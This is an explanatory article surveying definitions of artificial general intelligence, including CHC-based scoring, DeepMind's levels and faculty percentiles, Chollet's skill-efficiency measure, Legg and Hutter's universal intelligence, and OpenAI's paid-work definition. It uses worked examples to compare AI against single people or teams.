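# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether to compare AI with one person or with a team

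## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and why is it hard to test for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. People who use the term mostly agree on this, but disagree about which tasks belong in the range, which humans set the standard and how well the AI has to do. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), says that no universally accepted test exists, so claims of AGI are hard to verify. When Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating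 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. He argued that self-copying factories, or any fully automated war industry, would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in work such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud compared each system with a single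 human brain, but he expected many of them to work together. He wrote that manufacturers could copy them, with no need for twenty years of schooling, and network "armies" of them to attack large problems.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalled that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". He knew the title would annoy people because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

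Accounts of the date differ slightly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts the suggestion in 2001. Goertzel wrote "2002 or so", and a TIME profile of Legg (2023) also gives 2002. The suggestion cannot have come much later, because Peter Voss used the term in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), a chapter that went online in August of that year, though the forthcoming book still had "Real AI" in its title.

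In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the term "loosely speaking" for systems that have some understanding of and control over themselves, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one does not compare AI with people. Goertzel and Pennachin left out the comparison partly because they thought "Human-Level Intelligence", a phrase some researchers then preferred, was very difficult to define, since human competence varies so much from one task to another. Most later definitions compare AI with people again, which brings back the same difficulty.

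Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed too far, toward projects like the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down of everyone else's work, some of which later helped to advance machine intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

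Goertzel partly agrees. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, but some systems are more general than others. Gopnik's objection is serious for anyone who thinks general intelligence is a single all-purpose faculty. It is weaker against definitions that only count the kinds of task a system can do, and most definitions in use are like this.

### Generality and level

A system's generality is how many kinds of task it can do, and its level is how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser gives two examples of systems that have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate but would attempt almost any request a user could put into words.

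Researchers disagree about whether a definition of AGI should include a level of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it should not, and that AGI had therefore already arrived with the language models of the day, which could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replied in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that generality has to come with a measure of performance, so a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet qualify. More testing would not have settled the dispute, because both sides were looking at the same models and disagreed about what the term should mean.

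Ordinary usage has since moved the other way. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans. In the same article, Goertzel called the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to greater intelligence.

Generality also comes in degrees, so it is hard to say where "general" begins. Morris and colleagues grade performance on a scale of levels but sort systems into just two classes of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade breadth on a scale of five levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, their scale depends on the number and diversity of the tasks that a system masters. A graded scale describes real systems more accurately, since most of them lie somewhere between a calculator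 and a person. But someone still has to decide where on the scale AGI begins.

### Benchmarks, baselines and saturation

Researchers measure what AI can do mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few thousand school mathematics problems with known solutions. Evaluators commonly run a model on many benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that people take the results as evidence for or against general intelligence. The same paper cites AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 objection that a benchmark score measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without the system gaining any general ability to reason.

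This problem is especially acute with exams written for humans. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client and notice when a document is missing, and examiners rely on that without testing it. Mitchell argues that the same score from a machine does not justify the same inference. Tests can also underestimate ability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the distinction between performance and competence, under which a person or a machine may have an ability and still do badly because of how the tester set the task. Burnell and colleagues recommend precautions including private questions that no system can have seen in training, outside auditors, and more than one format for each ability.

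Calling a score "human-level" also requires a human baseline, which is how people score on the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Actual baselines often fall well short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists the common faults: small samples of easily recruited people, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators; different questions for the people and the models; and no estimate of uncertainty. So "human-level" describes a result on one benchmark against one group of people. A model that scores 75% might be above the average for the general public but below the average for doctoral students.

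*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and how long they had. It also asks developers to report differences between the human test and the AI's, such as grading people only on questions in their own field. If testers grade each expert only on their own subject and then pool the scores, they create a composite baseline that no single person may be able to reach.

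Benchmarks also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. To measure the crowding at the top, they take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by the statistical error of that gap:

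R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

and n is the number of questions. (The inner square root stops very large benchmarks from looking precise enough to separate any two models.) The saturation index is then exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and near 0 when it is large. Take a benchmark of 10,000 questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index is about 0.78, which the authors class as high. If the fifth scores 80%, the index falls to about 0.002.

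Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 showed saturation, and older ones showed it more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but having experts write or select the material helped. Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of their definition of saturation because good human baselines are often missing. A benchmark remains useful if models all pass the human baseline but still differ clearly from one another. Models can also have similar scores far below the baseline, which the authors call stagnation, and the index alone does not distinguish this from success. So a saturated benchmark is not in itself evidence of human-level ability, let alone of AGI. The ARC Prize organization gives this warning about its own ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions.

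### Five choices in any test of AGI

One well-known description of AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris and colleagues remark that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Anyone designing a test has to answer both questions and make three more choices: what counts as one AI, how much time and what resources each side gets, and where to put the pass mark.

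Some definitions base their tasks on a psychologist's list of mental abilities, and others on the work that people do for pay. Most leave out physical work. An older proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell says that definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI.

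The comparator is the person or group whose performance the AI must match. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Morris and colleagues measure each skill only against adults who possess it, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. An AI could easily meet the first standard but not the second. A team of people would be even harder to match.

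"One AI" also needs defining. A model normally works inside a harness, the software that supplies it with memory, tools and instructions, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system as users would meet it. They admit that this has an odd result, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A company may also use several models on one problem. OpenAI says that an internal model produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that it then used the public model GPT-6 Astra to formalize and check the proposed proof. The AGI Society cautions against crediting Astra with both models' work.

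Time and resources affect both sides. A system that fixes a programming fault in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours, but a test that records only correct answers would rate them equally. AI systems also give different answers on different runs, so an evaluator who counts the best of ten attempts will report a higher score than one who allows a single attempt. Learning also takes resources, and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first.

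A test also needs a pass mark. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and describe what it would mean for a system to beat the median person on all ten, or to reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Beating the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stricter test, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another if the scores are simply averaged, but not if the AI has to pass in every area separately.

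### An example with three specialists

Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions on law, medicine and engineering. A lawyer, a physician and an engineer each score 90 in their own field and 30 in the other two. An AI scores 70 in all three. The three people can also take the test as a team, with each person answering the questions in their own field.

| | Law | Medicine | Engineering | Average |
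|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Physician | 30 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Engineer | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| AI | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Team | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

On the test as a whole, the AI scores 20 points higher than every individual, but 20 points lower than the lawyer, the physician and the engineer in their own fields. It also scores 20 points lower than the team, overall and in each field.

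Small changes to the set-up reverse some of these results. If four-fifths of the questions were about law and the rest about the other two fields, the same lawyer would average 78 and beat the AI. The team scores 90 only if it sends every question to the right specialist. If it does so with probability p, its expected score is 30 + 60p. Choosing among the three members at random gives 50, the same as one person working alone, and the team beats the AI only when it chooses correctly more than two-thirds of the time. A tester who took the best human score in each field would get 90 even if the three specialists had never worked together.

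The AI scores 70 in each field in all of these comparisons. Whether that counts as matching human ability depends on which comparison a definition of AGI requires. The following sections discuss this for each definition.

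## What do definitions based on human mental abilities require?

One way to define AGI is to list the mental abilities that people have and require an AI to match all of them. Psychologists have tested these abilities for more than a century and sorted them into detailed lists, which AI researchers can use as a starting point. Researchers still have to make most of the other choices, including how to classify a system that is excellent at nine abilities but very poor at a tenth.

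### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its proficiency at them. The paper takes its tasks from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them, such as reasoning, and a single general factor at the top. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

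Hendrycks and colleagues divide 100 points equally among ten broad domains, then divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and 1 each for planning and adaptation. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning. It earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on earlier answers. The AGI score is the sum of all ten domain scores, and the pass mark is 100%.

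| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Naming the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
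| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying out text for 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which is tested with tasks such as summarizing the end of a user's draft novel from the day before and sticking to a user's preferences over time. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), by Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott, explains that the models stop learning when their training ends, so each new session starts afresh. Developers work around this by giving a model a lot of earlier text or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call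 such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that very long inputs take a lot of computing power and will not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and that looking up facts does not replace learning from experience.

Many of the other points GPT-5 lost were on tasks involving images or sound. Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, against an average of 88.9% for people. They also report that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems as text descriptions, and then beat most people. So some of the points a model loses for reasoning may be due to errors in perceiving images, and the ten domains are less separate than they appear in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, since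 most hard tasks draw on several abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one person. They require abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, "not a superhuman aggregate of all well-educated individuals' combined knowledge and skills". They call this human-level AI and distinguish it from "economy-level" AI, which would also need the specialized know-how of every trade. A full score is harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it represents someone who has mastered every dimension of the test, which is a good deal more than having a college degree.

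The framework lists tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone may grade a system using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. This makes the definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark but also less exact, and a difference of a few points between graders may not mean much. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is therefore for a model from 2025 and is a poor guide to how the newest systems would do.

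### How to combine uneven scores

GPT-5 has what researchers call a jagged profile, with perfect marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. A single total score hides this unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and objects to the ordinary average itself, because it lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He uses a family of averages instead. For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ,

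AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

where p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest domains pull the result down more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. At p = 0, where the formula breaks down, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. Suppose a system scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another. Its ordinary average is 50, its geometric mean is 30, and at p = −1 it gets 18.

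Fourati's own measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. It cuts GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He used figures that gave GPT-5 58% rather than 57%.)

These lower numbers depend heavily on how zeros are treated. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. An equally defensible floor of one in a hundred gives about 39% for the same profile. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs only in its memory-storage score, which rises from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average rises by 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. His objection to averaging is sound, but the geometric mean is very sensitive to small changes near zero, where the tests are probably least precise.

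He offers some outside support for the stricter score. GPT-5's 24% is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of it got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit and can be close by accident.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also disputes the weights. He points out that giving every domain 10% is itself a claim that all ten matter equally. In people, scores on reasoning tests correlate more strongly with the general factor than scores on speed tests do. He also argues that a system can learn even if it is slow, but cannot build on its experience if it retains nothing. He suggests basing the weights partly on these human correlations and partly on which abilities depend on which others. His illustrative set gives reasoning 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and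 speed 6%.

Reynolds gives memory storage a weight of only 7%, even though its absence is his main example of what equal weighting overlooks. With his weights, GPT-5 would score about 64%, which is higher than before. He presents the weights as a starting point and asks laboratories to report both totals. But his example shows that taking weights from human data can make a machine's worst failing count for less, because hardly any healthy person has that failing and it barely shows up in the data.

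Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. A model that does well today might do badly tomorrow in a new session without its earlier notes. He would retest it after delays and under altered conditions, and measure separately whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same, whether it retains what testers have taught it, and whether it corrects its own mistakes. The first measure uses the correlation between the old and new scores, so a system whose ten scores all fell by half would still look perfectly stable. Retention is the most useful measure here because it relates directly to the ability that GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked.

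Mitchell's doubt about giving human exams to machines also applies to psychologists' tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, distinguishes between the evidence for CHC theory, which comes from people, and later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI. Giving a test the same way every time makes its results repeatable, but does not show that the test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. When a person repeats a list of digits, psychologists learn something about how much that person can hold in mind, but a language model given the digits as text may only be copying them.

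### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on a grid instead of giving them a single total, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. The general column covers a "wide range" of non-physical tasks, which must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system need not think like a person or be conscious. It also need not be in use, because legal or ethical objections might prevent a capable system from being deployed.

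| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
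| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

There is also a level 0 for tools without AI, such as calculators. Morris and colleagues made these ratings in September 2023. In a revision two years later, they renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but did not update the ratings, so the last column does not assess current models.

"Levels of AGI" describes "Competent AGI" as the closest match for most earlier definitions, but places OpenAI's definition, which concerns paid work, closer to "Exceptional AGI". Two people could therefore agree about where a system belongs in the paper's grid and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

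A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks that is. They expect it to be very high, though probably not 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent. An uneven system that beats the median skilled adult on 80% of tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but is still at the Emerging level if it means at least 90%.

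There is also no finished list of tasks from which to calculate the share. Morris and colleagues propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A system is not an AGI at a given level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot do adequately. It passes, for practical purposes, once its remaining failures are too rare or peculiar to matter. This makes a claim of AGI much easier to refute than to prove.

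The comparison group also changes from task to task, because Morris and colleagues measure each skill only against adults who have it. Hardly anyone has every skill, so the medians together form a composite standard drawn from different people. Each comparison is still with individuals. Even a level 5 system, which they call artificial superintelligence, only has to do better than every individual human, not better than several people working together.

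In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is, and that classifying it as either "narrow" or "general" does not show this. Their scale has five levels: one specific task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4), and all human cognitive domains (G.5). They put the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

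The scale reveals a hidden disagreement about what AGI means. Someone who defines it as handling "most" human cognitive tasks is describing G.4, while someone who defines it as handling all of them is describing G.5. However, the scale is coarse, since the two language models get the same grade despite the gap in their abilities, and it has no percentiles. A complete description would need both the finer scale for breadth and Morris and colleagues' levels for performance.

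### A measured sample of people

In 2026, DeepMind researchers proposed a way of filling in what the grid leaves vague. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, do not cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
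- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, test whether a system can use several of the basic faculties together. Unlike the earlier framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, this list has no separate faculty for mathematics or speed. Burnell and colleagues would record speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Their list also includes attention and metacognition, which are not separate domains in the earlier framework.

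Under the protocol, evaluators test the AI on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate the percentage of those people the AI outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A memory score of 57 would mean the AI did better than 57% of the sample, whereas 57% in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework is a share of the available points.

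Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles but do not officially name one of them AGI. They write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median in all ten faculties could match at least half the sample in each and would probably do well in many real situations. At most half of the people in the sample could meet that standard. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

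The two frameworks can judge the same system's memory very differently. Burnell and colleagues measure how well a system keeps track of information over time and deliberately ignore the mechanism. They also test the whole product, including its built-in tools. A model that keeps a notebook and consults it could therefore score well on memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to regard the notebook as a contortion. Burnell and colleagues do see a limit to allowing tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of its knowledge of history, evaluators end up measuring its ability to search.

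So far this is mostly a plan. The profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, and they are based on imaginary human scores. Good tests exist for some faculties, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026 they announced a public competition, with $200,000 in prizes, to fill these gaps and improve tests of executive functions. Entrants had a month to design new tests, and the organizers planned to name the winners on June 1. It is unclear whether anyone has yet given a full set of tests to the proposed sample of people, which must happen before any AI can have a percentile on this scale.

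### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who started the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than as a collection of skills already acquired. On this view, an AGI can learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a person learning the same skill.

Chollet's formal definition is long, but at its center is a ratio. For each task, roughly,

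efficiency = difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is an average of this over a range of tasks. The top line is large when the situations in the test are very different from those in which the system practiced. The bottom line counts what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after twenty games and the other after a million. A normal benchmark would give them equal marks. Chollet would rate the first program far higher, as long as it did not arrive with a store of knowledge about very similar games.

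The ARC puzzles are an attempt to test this. In the early versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so people and machines start on a more equal footing than in an exam on law or chemistry.

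Between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, concludes that people can solve every task without prior training, but this does not show that any single person can solve them all. If different people solve different tasks, "solvable by humans" is another composite standard.

According to the same report, the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private test, at 20 cents per task. Cost per task is a useful check on systems that win by using huge amounts of computing power, but it doesn't fully match Chollet's definition because it leaves out everything the system learned before the test. For a language model, that earlier training accounts for most of the cost. The newer ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize's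 *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this baseline was originally the second-best human.

Chollet's definition of AGI covers "any skill a human can learn", which includes playing the violin, running a meeting and speaking Finnish. No set of grid puzzles tests these. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles within on-the-spot reasoning, which supplies only a tenth of their score. A high ARC score is therefore good evidence of one important ability, but it cannot show that a system meets Chollet's definition. The puzzles also may not isolate reasoning very well. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. The models' performance dropped sharply, though people would hardly notice the difference in size, so a low score does not always show a failure to learn.

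### A measure without a human comparator

All of these definitions need people to set the standard. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they described intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

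The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It supplies the agent with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could in principle simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
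- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The measure adds up the agent's expected success in every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Without a rule like this, the sum could grow without limit, because there are infinitely many environments. The rule also favors agents that try simple theories about their surroundings before complicated ones.

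Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, mainly because there is no general way to calculate K. Any program that simulates an environment gives an upper limit for K, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing a result, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and some environments go on forever. An evaluator can approximate Υ by sampling simple environments and stopping each run after a fixed time, but the result then depends on the sample and the time limit. It also depends on the programming language, since an environment that is short to describe in one language may be long in another.

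Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make the best possible decisions across all computable environments and achieve the highest possible Υ. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes, AIXI is uncomputable, so it serves as an ideal, not a design. Legg and Hutter still use the idea. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese press account of a DeepMind report on which they both worked, lists three grades of machine intelligence: AGI, artificial superintelligence and "Universal AI".

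The formula can rank two agents, at least in theory, but no value of Υ marks the start of AGI. One could use a person's score as the threshold, but that would bring back the comparison with humans and the question of which person to choose. The agent could equally be a team, because the formula depends only on the agent's actions, regardless of how many minds produced them.

A definition that doesn't refer to people also leaves out what they care about. Legg and Hutter's set of environments contains every computable puzzle and game, and hardly any of them resemble a conversation, a hospital or a courtroom. An agent could score highly mainly by doing well in very simple environments and still be unable to hold a conversation. Hendrycks, Morris, Burnell and Chollet all accept an untidy human standard partly because it keeps the test close to abilities that people recognize and value.

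## What do definitions based on paid work require?

Some definitions of AGI are based on the work that people do for pay. The best-known is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, which uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not repeat the definition.

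One advantage of using paid work as a standard is that employers already decide which tasks are worth paying for, so nobody has to list mental abilities and weight them. The results also bear directly on jobs and wages, which is one reason people outside the field care about AGI. But "work" can mean a task, a job or everything a company produces, and each is a much higher standard than the last.

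### Nilsson's employment test

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an earlier version in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably.

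Engineers might try to pass such a test by building a different machine for every job. Nilsson opposed this and argued for general-purpose systems that could be taught a job, as a new employee is. OpenAI's definition does not mention learning, but it is stricter in another way because it requires an AI to outperform people, not just do the job acceptably.

### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

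"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to direct every step, but OpenAI does not specify how much supervision it would allow. Suppose an AI drafts a contract without help and a lawyer then reads every page before the client sees it. The AI is autonomous while it drafts, yet the firm still needs the lawyer. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous, since it may simply refer to AGIs in general or may allow a large collection of specialist programs to qualify together.

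"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. An AI might write a better market report than a human analyst but need computing power that costs more than the analyst's salary. The employer would then keep the analyst, even though the AI would score higher on a test of ability.

"Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. If an AI can do only 80% of the tasks in every occupation, it can do most tasks but no complete job. In an economy where 60 workers earn $30,000 each and 40 earn $100,000 each, an AI that can replace only the better-paid group can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 69% of the wages.

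Wages also change as AI improves. If AI makes a service very cheap, that service's share of total wages falls and people move into work that AI cannot do. A test based on current wages could show AI doing a smaller share of valuable work after it had taken over a whole occupation than before. Fixing the list of jobs at a date such as 2018 would avoid this, but the list would slowly go out of date.

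Most definitions based on mental abilities exclude physical work, but OpenAI's wording does not. Read literally, it covers nursing, cooking, driving and building houses. Including physical work matters more if the measure is jobs rather than wages. Office work tends to pay better than manual work, so an AI without a body could probably do the work that earns a majority of wages before it could do a majority of jobs.

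OpenAI also does not say whether "humans" means average workers, good ones or the best. The word "most" in its definition applies to the work, not the humans. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column on the company's agreements, restates the definition as outperforming most humans at valuable work, which is a different standard. An AI that outperformed 60% of the people in every occupation would meet the Reuters version, but someone who took "humans" to mean competent professionals would say that it failed the original.

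### One worker or the whole organization

"Humans" could also mean people working together. Organizations produce most of what customers buy, so anyone who defines AGI by valuable work has some reason to compare AI with a department or a company.

An insurance claim might pass through five people: a clerk, an investigator, a medical assessor, someone who calculates the payment and a manager who approves it. If each person does their step correctly 95% of the time, mistakes are independent and nobody checks anyone else's work, only 77% of claims come out right (0.95⁵). If colleagues catch and correct four-fifths of the mistakes at each step, each step is right 99% of the time and 95% of claims come out right.

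An AI that matches each of the five people at their own step, but does not catch mistakes, would get 77% of claims right, while the department gets 95%. A benchmark that tested the five steps separately would score the AI and the people equally on every step. In practice the AI might do worse than 77%, because a model that misreads a document once may well misread it the same way later.

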